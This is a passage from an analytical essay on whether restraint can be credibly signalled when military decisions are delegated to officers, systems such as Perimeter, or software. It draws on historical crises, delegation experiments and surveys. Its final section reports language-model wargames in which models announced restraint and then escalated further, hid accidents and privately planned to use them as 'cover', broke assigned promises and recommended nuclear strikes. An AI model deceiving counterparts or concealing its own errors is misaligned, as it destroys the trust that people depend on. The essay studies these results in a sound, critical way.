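British intelligence dated the exercise to November 2–11, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites a US Air Force report that contradicts those dates. The dates matter because Miles's argument depends partly on the alert ending just as the nuclear phase began. If the Soviet Union feared that the exercise would conceal an attack, it should have stayed on alert then.

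The United States had also tried to show restraint. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. The Warsaw Pact documents that Miles describes suggest that the other side recognized it as one. They do not show that the leaders' absence convinced anyone, since Warsaw Pact intelligence also knew the script and had a spy at NATO headquarters.

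American analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was really afraid, and their views changed over time, according to an editorial note in the State Department's history. In 1984 an official estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board objected to the certainty of this judgment. It wanted analysts to estimate how likely each interpretation was to be right and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Orland's 40 percent threshold rests on the same comparison. Even if Soviet fear was unlikely, ignoring it could have been much more dangerous than taking unnecessary care with the next exercise.

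### Perimeter: a retaliation system kept secret

The Advisory Board also described a weakness in Soviet command that helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted an automated system. Probably no more than three political leaders could authorize a nuclear launch, and in most cases they would have ten minutes or less to decide after confirming an attack. If they failed to act, the missiles would stay in their silos. Three Soviet leaders, all in poor health, died in office between November 1982 and March 1985.

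Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, explain how it worked:

1. Someone turned the system on.
2. Sensors measured radiation, ground shocks and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
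4. If the link was dead, the system transferred the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

The officer could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles, so a person still made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not build it.

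The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985 without announcing it. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. American planners who hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership could not be deterred by a system they did not know about. In Koçkesen and Ok's model, an opponent can draw conclusions from a delegate whose contract is secret, but only because the opponent can see the delegate.

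Perimeter may nevertheless have made the Soviet Union more restrained. In 2009 the journalist Nicholas Thompson reported that former Soviet officers argued it took pressure off leaders who received an uncertain warning. The leaders could turn the system on and wait, knowing that the country could still retaliate if the warning proved correct.

Suppose a leader loses 100 units in any nuclear war, and another 50 if his country is destroyed and cannot strike back. If he launches on a warning, he loses 100. If he waits, he loses nothing if the warning is false and 150 if it is real. He therefore does better to launch if he thinks the warning is more than 67 percent likely to be real. If Perimeter makes retaliation 90 percent certain, his average loss from waiting during a real attack falls to 105. He should then wait unless he is more than 95 percent sure the warning is real.

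An American who knew about Perimeter could have made the same calculation and had less reason to fear that a false alarm would lead to war. But the system was secret, so it could not reassure anyone in Washington. It could still calm Soviet leaders, though the evidence that it did is thin. That evidence comes largely from people who worked on the system, and there is no known crisis in which a leader waited because of it.

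Disclosing Perimeter might not have been purely reassuring either. Americans could have worried that the system would register an earthquake and a broken cable as a nuclear attack. They might also have seen it mainly as a threat, and surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz give some evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more believable. To reassure Washington, Moscow would have had to show that the system responded only to explosions on Soviet soil, and that turning it on was a way to avoid launching early.

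### July 1988: Iran Air 655

In 1988 the United States had warships in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. It had fought Iranian forces at sea that April but was not trying to start a wider war. On July 3 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air passenger plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

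The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane climbing along a civilian air route. But members of the crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain, William Rogers, that it was descending toward the ship. Rogers decided to fire. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how these crew members understood the data.

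When a warship whose Aegis system included some of the world's most advanced radar destroyed an airliner on a scheduled flight, Iranian leaders said the attack was deliberate. The system's reputation for excellence made the true explanation, that the attack was a mistake, harder to believe. A state that advertises the accuracy of its automated weapons may also find it harder to convince others that an accident was unintended.

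American officials made the explanation even less credible. They first said that the plane had been descending and outside its air route, but Fogarty's investigation contradicted both statements. They also did not admit for years that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. Reagan expressed deep regret but called the shooting a proper defensive action. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal responsibility.

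Two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution it had resisted for a year. Historians often count the incident among the reasons, because Iranian leaders seem to have feared that the United States was about to enter the war openly on Iraq's side. Iran had also lost important territory since April and was short of money and recruits, so it may have accepted the ceasefire anyway. If the shootdown influenced the decision, it worked as a threat the United States had not meant to make. A stronger Iran might have responded by attacking American ships.

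The United States had been the observer in a similar case five years earlier. When the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, Reagan called it a massacre. Miles found a record in the East German archives of a private conversation in which a senior KGB official said that Soviet forces had been convinced the plane was spying and would not have fired had they known the truth. That November the Politburo decided not to shoot down any more foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. The decision was a real act of restraint, but it was recorded in secret minutes that foreign governments could not see.

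### Crises in which observers recognized restraint

Historians and strategists study these five episodes because they were dangerous. Crises in which both sides correctly judged each other to be restrained usually get less attention. A well-documented episode can therefore show that a particular kind of failure is possible, but these five cannot show how often restraint is misread. They also cannot show that delegation makes misreading more common, because that would require comparing them with similar crises in which leaders kept control of every decision.

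New documents can change how a case is interpreted. Miles notes that scholars have often cited Able Archer in studies of deterrence and crisis behavior, and that so few such cases are known that reinterpreting one changes the overall conclusions. The available documents are also a biased sample, because governments keep many of the most relevant ones secret.

If Miles is right about the Soviet leadership, Able Archer is mainly a case in which an observer recognized restraint. Khrushchev also recognized restraint when he accepted Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, though Robert Kennedy also had to assure the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

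Governments have also learned to make restraint easier to recognize. In March 2022, after Russia put its nuclear forces on higher alert during its invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon postponed a missile test from Vandenberg, where nobody had canceled the 1962 launch. A week later, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. The missile was unarmed and the two countries were not in a crisis, so this was a much easier test than Orland's.

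People made the final decisions in all of the historical cases, and their involvement sometimes prevented a disaster and sometimes caused one. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his conclusion. The crew of the *Vincennes*, however, would have done better to trust their computer. So even if Orland knew that a person makes the final decision in Suvia, it could not infer from that whether to expect more restraint or less.

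## Experiments with people facing delegates and automated threats

Researchers can set up small contests in which only the chain of command differs, which is impossible with a historical crisis such as July 1914. They randomly assign people to face a human opponent, a delegate or a machine, and compare how the groups behave. The subjects are mostly students playing for a few euros or citizens answering questions about an imaginary war, so applying the results to a government requires some caution.

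In most of these experiments, the person using the delegate wants to get a larger share of some money or frighten an opponent. Few involve a problem like Suvia's, which is to convince Orland that a delegate will hold back.

### Bargaining through a delegate

Economists often study delegation with the ultimatum game, a take-it-or-leave-it offer like the one in Koçkesen and Ok's example. If the responder refuses the offer, both players get nothing. When proposers can choose any division, responders nearly always accept an even split and nearly always refuse less than a fifth, even though a small share is better than nothing.

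Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers kept a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether using a delegate was required or optional. Sutan and Vranceanu report in *Lying about Delegation* that 73 percent of proposers used a delegate when given the choice. The delegate did not commit the proposer to anything, so the gain did not come from commitment. Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that responders could no longer blame the proposer for a low offer, or did not want to punish the delegate by refusing the offer.

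In this experiment, responders who used a delegate did worse if the proposer could not observe the arrangement. Proposers expected such a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer, so they made tougher offers. Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer would expect the delegate to be less willing to accept one, but their argument works only if the responder chose to hire the delegate and the proposer thinks about why.

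However, looking soft in this game is different from looking restrained, because the responder's delegate can only accept or refuse an offer and cannot attack.

Experiments with competing firms cast doubt on whether people give delegates the incentives that theory recommends. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which gives a manager a reason to produce more aggressively. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, but they rarely did. They were right to avoid it, because managers with different contracts did not respond to each other as the theory predicted.

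Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, studied a situation closer to Suvia's. In games with strategic complements, a player who expects gentler behavior from a rival does best by becoming gentler too. In theory, a player should therefore appoint a cooperative delegate, much as Suvia might install a restrained battery so that Orland can relax. Few subjects gave their delegates cooperative incentives. The delegates cooperated more than theory predicted anyway, which may explain why the subjects saw no need to encourage it. Because these incentives were rarely used, the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would have reassured anyone.

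Chlass and Miettinen let some players bind themselves before an ultimatum game, so that backing down later was impossible or extremely expensive. Responders used these commitments to their own advantage, but less than theory predicts.

### Noisy reports and costly observation

Huck and Müller ran a laboratory test of Bagwell's theorem, in which the slightest observation noise can destroy the value of commitment. First movers still committed themselves as long as the noise was small, and second movers still acted on what they saw. In *An Experimental Study of Commitment in Stackelberg Games with Observation Costs* (2004), Morgan and Várdy charged the second mover to see the first mover's move. Commitment kept most of its value when the charge was small but lost it when the charge was large.

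These results support the more hopeful models, in which the observer has enough doubt to keep reading its reports. But the players knew exactly how noisy the signal was or how much it would cost to look, which Orland would not know.

The games also came from models of competing firms, in which the first mover commits to a large output and the rival backs off. The Suvian game has the same mathematical structure, but the first mover commits to holding back. People who back off after a noisy report of aggression might not lower their guard after an equally noisy report of restraint, since wrongly believing the report of restraint could be much more dangerous.

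### False claims of delegation

Sutan and Vranceanu asked what happens when a proposer can lie about who made the decision. Each group of three had 200 units to divide, worth four euros, and the responder could receive either 30 or 80 of them. The responder saw the offer and a message from the proposer but could not check whether the message was true.

| Who really decided | Message to the responder | Proposer gets | Delegate gets | Responder gets |
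|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate, choosing the low offer | "Delegated" | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| The delegate, choosing the high offer | "Delegated" | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| The proposer, honestly | "Not delegated" | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| The proposer, lying | "Delegated" | 160 | 10 | 30 |

The 10 units in the last row pay the delegate for acting as a scapegoat. If the responder refuses, everyone gets nothing.

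Sutan and Vranceanu ran three versions of the experiment with 255 students in Dijon. In the first, proposers could not send messages or lie, and responders accepted 66 percent of low offers. In the second, 43 percent of proposers falsely claimed to have delegated, and responders accepted 72 percent of low offers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the third, the delegate could refuse to be the scapegoat, which forced the proposer to make the high offer openly. About 19 percent of delegates refused, giving up their 10 units, but the share of proposers who tried to lie rose to 53 percent. Responders accepted about 85 percent of low offers. The researchers think responders may have expected that someone in the chain had been honest.

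If so, they were too trusting. In the second version, proposers claimed that a delegate had made 148 of the low offers, and 116 of those claims (78 percent) were lies. In the third version, 68 percent were lies. Responders could not have known these percentages, but their screens showed the payoffs, and lying offered the proposer the most. In a simple game without a delegate, where the proposer openly kept 170 units and offered 30, responders accepted only 54 percent of the time.

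Each student made several decisions, so the observations are not independent, and Sutan and Vranceanu treat their statistical tests as rough checks. Their design also makes honesty hard to separate from generosity. A proposer who admitted making the decision had to offer 80 units, while one who lied had to offer 30. The 37 percent who chose the honest option in the second version may have disliked lying or just wanted to share.

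Suvia could tell a similar lie by attacking deliberately and blaming its software. If Orland's leaders reacted like the responders in Dijon, they would excuse the attack more readily than they should. Iranian leaders, by contrast, rejected a true claim that the *Vincennes* had shot down an airliner by mistake. People's reactions to losing 50 units to a stranger are a poor guide to how they would judge an attack by an enemy.

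A sender might try to avoid such suspicion by giving the decision to an independent person with nothing to gain. *Trust in Third Parties* covers experiments in which a player whom another has trusted can let a third party decide about repayment. But the sender may still influence this person in private. The paper gives the example of a finance chief who promises an auditing firm a multi-year contract in return for favorable reports. Orland would have the same worry about an inspector whom Suvia paid.

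### Committing through a program

Some experiments give people a machine to act for them instead of a human delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, all players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, each has a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

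If everyone pays 2 units every round, the group reaches the target exactly. But a player who pays less keeps more, as long as the others make up the difference.

In one version, people chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them. In another, they adjusted a simple program, for example by telling it to pay 4 units whenever the others had paid less than a certain amount in the previous round. Once the game began, they could not interfere. A further version mixed people with programs taken from successful groups, and the people did not know which players were programs.

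| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Programs that people chose | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Programs that people adjusted | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| People and programs together | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices. A program follows its plan even when a person might be tempted to save money in the last few rounds, or might feel betrayed and stop paying. Like a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, the participants gave up the ability to change course, but they did so to cooperate. The experiment is some of the best laboratory evidence that delegating to a machine can help people keep to a cooperative plan.

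The numbers are small, however. Across the first three versions, 7 of 35 groups failed, and 4 of those were among the 12 groups of people. If delegation had no effect, at least 4 of the 7 failures would fall among the groups of people about 16 percent of the time by chance.

Deciding in advance may also matter more than using a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. The researchers got the same result when they asked people to write down beforehand what they would do in every possible situation. A government could perhaps get some of this benefit by writing its rules of engagement before a crisis and keeping people in charge of carrying them out.

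When people adjusted their own programs, 41 percent chose one that paid more when the others had paid too little, and 31 percent chose one that always paid 2. Only 10 percent chose a program that mainly rewarded generosity with generosity, and 8 percent chose one that never paid. So people who had to fix a rule in advance often made it forgiving. In a crisis, a state with such a rule would tolerate a stray aircraft, but it would also encourage an aggressive neighbor to take advantage. The players in this experiment did not face an enemy who wanted them to fail.

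The players also wrongly believed that programs would contribute less than people. If Orland's leaders shared this belief, they would underestimate the restraint of a machine that behaved well. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. They also cite an experiment in which people cheated about three times as often when dealing with a machine as with a person. Orland's pilots might therefore act more boldly toward an automated battery than toward one with a human crew.

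A fixed program can fail even when its owner means well. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's programs for these delegates were imprecise. A group that ends up with 118 units instead of 120 has missed the target, and nobody can correct a program that is already running. A firing rule that is almost right could fail in the same way, with more serious consequences.

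Human delegates have a different weakness, because they interpret their instructions. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (Haruvy and Roth, 2022), proposers set a maximum or minimum for the offer that an intermediary would make. The intermediaries could not cross this limit, but when choosing an offer within it, they treated it much like a nonbinding suggestion about what to offer. A Suvian officer who is told he may fire at anything within ten kilometers might similarly conclude that the government wants him to be aggressive, whereas a simple machine would apply the rule as written.

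Researchers have not settled whether machines generally make people more or less cooperative. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect of delegation to AI on cooperation and honesty as an open question. It also describes experiments in which players with fixed, cooperative behavior stabilized cooperation among more selfish people in repeated games, but Suvia and Orland may not have many rounds in which to learn from each other.

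### An automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the most direct test of how people react when a state hands a military decision to a machine. They surveyed two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). All three groups read about a war in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend.

Respondents first read an ambiguous threat. In it, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and mentions that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. He does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO carries out such an attack. In the human version of this threat, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the automated version, he announces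 that an AI system will launch the weapon if early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. They also said whether they would support crossing the line.

| Study | Respondents | Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier if NATO crossed the line? | Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Did it make an accident seem likelier? |
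|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| October 2024 | 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, making the threat explicit had a large effect. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, whether human or automated, 56 percent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automating the threat also increased strong opposition to crossing the line, from 10.9 percent among people who read the human version to 20 percent among those who read the automated version.

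The wording of the first study may have exaggerated the difference. The automated version said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, while the human version reminded readers that the decision was still Putin's. A real system might well have an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed both sentences from the later studies. The automated version also said that the system was already switched on, so some respondents may have found the threat more believable because Russia had taken an extra step to prepare for war, regardless of who or what would make the final decision.

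Public surveys often predict how politicians will respond. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 experiments in which the effects on elites and the public went in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. But other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and their own results add to that evidence. The MPs thought automation barely changed the chance of nuclear use, yet it made them less willing to risk crossing the line.

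Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason or bargain with a computer, and this may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The effect was modest, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

### The risk that remains after compliance

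These results can also be read in light of Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance. NATO gains from holding back only if doing so makes a nuclear strike less likely. If automation makes a strike seem more likely whether or not NATO crosses the line, the threat sounds more frightening but gives NATO no stronger reason to comply.

In the first study, automation made the threat more believable but reduced assurance by a similar amount. It raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 13 points if NATO did not.

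The MPs' average answers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. With Putin in control, they put the chance of a strike at 38.5 percent if NATO crossed the line and the chance of a mistaken strike at 26.3 percent if it did not. By their estimates, then, holding back would reduce the risk of a strike by about 12 points. With the computer in control, the figures were 39.1 and 28.2 percent, a reduction of about 11 points. The difference between the two reductions is too small to distinguish from chance, but there is no sign that automation made compliance more attractive.

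This comparison is an inference from the published figures, and Schwartz and Horowitz interpret the fear of accidents differently. They argue that in nuclear brinkmanship, where each side tries to frighten the other by raising the risk of disaster, a greater fear of accidents might make the target back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and leads Russia to turn the system off, but less sense if the system stays on, because NATO would still face the same risk of an accident after giving in.

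The survey also asked only about mistakes. Some respondents may have feared that Putin would deliberately use a nuclear weapon even if NATO complied. A computer with a fixed rule could reduce that fear, in which case the comparison would make automation look worse for assurance than it is. To measure this, researchers would have to ask how likely a strike would be after compliance, whatever its cause.

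Explicit threats had other drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, support military spending more, and support nuclear disarmament less. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen these reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the reactions were already so strong that they had little room to grow.

The experiment involves almost no opacity. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. They also knew the rule that would trigger it. Orland has no such information about the Suvian batteries. Schwartz and Horowitz recognize that uncertainty about whether a system is on could weaken an automated threat, and leave the question to future research.

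### Replacing the threat with a promise

In the survey by Cebul and colleagues, past restraint made China's assurances more believable to Americans. This came closer to testing a promise, but the restraint had been shown by a government that made its own decisions. If Suvia replaces its battery crews with software, Orland has to decide whether the crews' good record is evidence of how the program will behave. It faces the same question after every major update.

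Delegation could also weaken the penalties that are supposed to make a promise credible. In laboratory games that Sutan and Vranceanu review, people punished an unkind decision less severely if the person responsible had delegated it. Suvia's voters and allies might likewise forgive an attack by an automated battery that they would have punished if a minister had ordered it. Breaking the vow not to attack would then bring a smaller penalty than Orland had assumed.

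The threat of punishment can make up for this when the delegate is human, though it would have no such effect on a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher in which other players could punish unfair decisions. People delegated more often, because the punishment then fell on the delegate. But the delegates wanted to avoid punishment and tended to choose fairer outcomes, so fair results were about as common as without delegation.

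A test of Suvia's problem could keep the Estonian scenario and replace the threat with a promise. For example, Putin might announce that Russia will not use a nuclear weapon unless one explodes on Russian territory. Half the respondents would read that he would make the launch decision himself, and the other half that a computer would make it and could not launch under any other condition. In each half, some would also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the arrangement, while the rest would have only Putin's word. All respondents would then estimate the chance of a Russian strike and say whether NATO should attack first.

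If confirmation by intelligence agencies made people trust the computer's promise much more but barely changed their trust in Putin's, opacity would be the main obstacle to believing the computer, and better inspections might help. If people still doubted the computer after the agencies had confirmed its rule, they would probably be worried that it might malfunction. Russia would then need to provide evidence that the system follows the rule.

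## Simulated crises played by language models

Surveys like Schwartz and Horowitz's show how people react to a machine that makes military decisions, but not how the machine would behave or how a second machine would respond to it. Researchers have started to study both by having language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival states. Earlier wargames mainly measured how far the models escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which eight simulated nations chose among 27 actions over a 14-day crisis, and no model de-escalated.

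Newer simulations also record what a model announces before it acts, so researchers can examine whether announced restraint predicts conduct and whether an opposing model treats it as predictive.

### Announcing one move and making another

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crisis games, totaling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in a territorial dispute.

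The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Each option had a number that the models could not see: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first nuclear strike on a military target, and 1000 for a nuclear attack on cities. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and rated its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
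3. It chose a signal, which was the move it announced, and an action, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect at once. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference.
5. On the next turn, each model saw the other's last signal beside its last action.

Payne measured the gap between signal and action by subtracting one number from the other, and counted an action within 50 points of the signal as a match.

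| Model | Matched its signal | Escalated further than announced | Escalated less than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne breaks the figures down by escalation level only for Claude.

| Level | Matched | Bluffed (did less) | Exceeded the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
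| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. This pattern may look stronger than it is, because the rungs are close together at the bottom of the ladder and far apart at the top. A model that announced military exercises (40) but launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as having kept its word, while one that announced moving nuclear weapons forward (175) but tested one in the atmosphere (250) would not. The measure therefore misses some of the broken promises that would matter most to Orland.

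Payne also seems to have sorted the results by what Claude did, but an observer has to start from what Claude announced. Suppose a model announces restraint 100 times and attacks after 10 of those announcements. It also announces five attacks and carries them all out. Two-thirds of its 15 attacks then went beyond what it had announced, but it kept 90 percent of its promises of restraint. Orland would need to know the second figure, which Payne's tables do not contain.

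### Restraint that the opponent recognized

GPT-5.2 came closest to being a restrained sender. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents identified this pattern, escalated, and won all four games it played against other models. When it played a copy of itself for 40 turns in one of these scenarios, neither side went beyond talk of using nuclear weapons.

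The opposing models recognized restraint and took advantage of it. The scoring rewarded this, since a player gained territory by escalating further than its rival. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Orland's problem is different because it wants to stand down if it can do so safely. The result still fits Schelling's point that promises and threats depend on each other, because GPT-5.2's opponents could believe that it would hold back regardless of what they did.

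One scenario resembles the island crisis more closely. Both players received intelligence that the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Claude distrusted this intelligence and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually escalated and won. Gemini had read the opening move correctly but could not rely on it for the rest of the game.

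Twelve games had deadlines. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight it played, and its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. In one game, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would take everything. Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals perfectly for five turns and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2, which was behind, used a nuclear weapon on the last turn and won. Its earlier signals had been accurate, but it sent them while it still had time to recover.

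It is hard to say how much of this change the deadlines caused, because Payne gave deadlines only to certain scenarios, and the wording of those scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning about the destruction of the player's regime and the advice that "all options must be considered".

The models' ratings of each other's credibility were a poor guide to danger. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's signals highly credible 52 percent of the time and Claude's 51 percent, although Claude escalated beyond its signals nearly twice as often. An observer who fears attack should worry much more about an opponent that exceeds its signals than about one that doesn't carry out its threats.

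The timing of the signals also limits what the game can show about reassurance. A model received its opponent's signal only after the action the signal described had taken place. A false signal could damage the sender's reputation, but it could not make the recipient less cautious on that turn. Suvia's hotline message, by contrast, arrives while Orland is still deciding.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

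Payne included accidents to represent technical failures, miscommunication and unauthorized action. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance depended on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation. The simulation told only the model whose action was replaced that the change was an accident.

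Accidents happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote in its private reasoning that an accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini wrote that an accident would make its threats more frightening.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 attributed "a consistent escalation bias" to Claude. Payne compares this to a well-known human error, in which people explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents had little besides the moves themselves to judge by, because an accident looked exactly like a choice and no player ever reported one. It is also unclear from the games whether reporting an accident would have helped, since an aggressive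 player could have made the same report after a deliberate attack.

The accidents also distort the measure of honesty. In one game GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action, but an accident turned it into an attack on cities (1000). Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000, and presents it as the climax of a deception. The published rates imply that models exceeded their signals about 105 times. If the other figures were calculated the same way, the 46 accidents could account for up to 44 percent of these cases.

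A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne for making every accident an escalation and then counting accidents in the totals for the models' behavior. Two of the three times a model reached all-out nuclear war were accidents, both involving GPT-5.2. The post has a point about the totals, because accidents are not evidence of what the models chose to do. But accidents that only escalate are a reasonable choice for studying Orland's fear of a malfunctioning battery.

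### Messages that arrived too late

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler crisis. In each period, two models each chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Four models played 20 games each under every set of rules.

Without communication, 65 percent of games ended in war. When the models could send each other public messages, the share fell to 42.5 percent. Although the messages were not binding, they appear to have reassured the other side.

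What the messages contained can have made little difference. Of the 34 wars in games with messages, 33 began in the first period, before either model had seen a message. Once a game got past that period, peace almost always lasted, with messages (46 of 47 games) or without them (28 of 29). The models were apparently more willing to hold back at the start because they knew a channel existed. One GPT-5 player used the channel to propose that neither side attack without announcing it a round ahead. Suvia and Orland might want this kind of rule, but Chupilkin does not report how often models kept such promises.

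Chupilkin also tested deadlines more cleanly than Payne, because the only change was to tell the models that the game would last exactly ten periods. Every game then ended in war, and three-quarters of those wars began in the first period. Anthropic's Sonnet had started no wars in two-player games without a known end point, but it fought in all 20 of its games with a known end point.

### The same model under different instructions

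Touchent (2026) also tested GPT-5.2, along with eight other models, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. The models advised a nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt stated that the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of the experiment, even when it was sure to win without launching. In Payne's games without deadlines, it had used nuclear weapons in only one of six.

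The two results are compatible, since Touchent's model faced a final round and no danger of retaliation. But they show that an observer can infer little about a model's restraint from its name. Small changes to the instructions also affected how often a model launched. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 percent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese instead produced 37 percent.

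A language model may make different decisions even when its instructions are identical. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in many variants and asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Even if Suvia told Orland exactly which model it used and what the prompt was, Orland might still not know what the model would recommend that night.

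The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea included a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10 percent of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect the countries' real doctrines. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats, since every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. No opponent responded in these scenarios, so the results don't show whether anyone would have believed a promise.

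### Promises in economic games

Two experiments tested promises more directly, though in economic games rather than military crises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models were told what they and the other players had publicly promised to do, then chose an action. They broke their promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios. When a model could gain by breaking its promise, it did so 38.4 percent of the time if this would harm the group and 72.9 percent if it would not. The lower figure is closer to Suvia's situation, where a broken promise harms the other side. However, the researchers assigned the promises and told the models to maximize their payoff. A model might treat a promise of its own differently.

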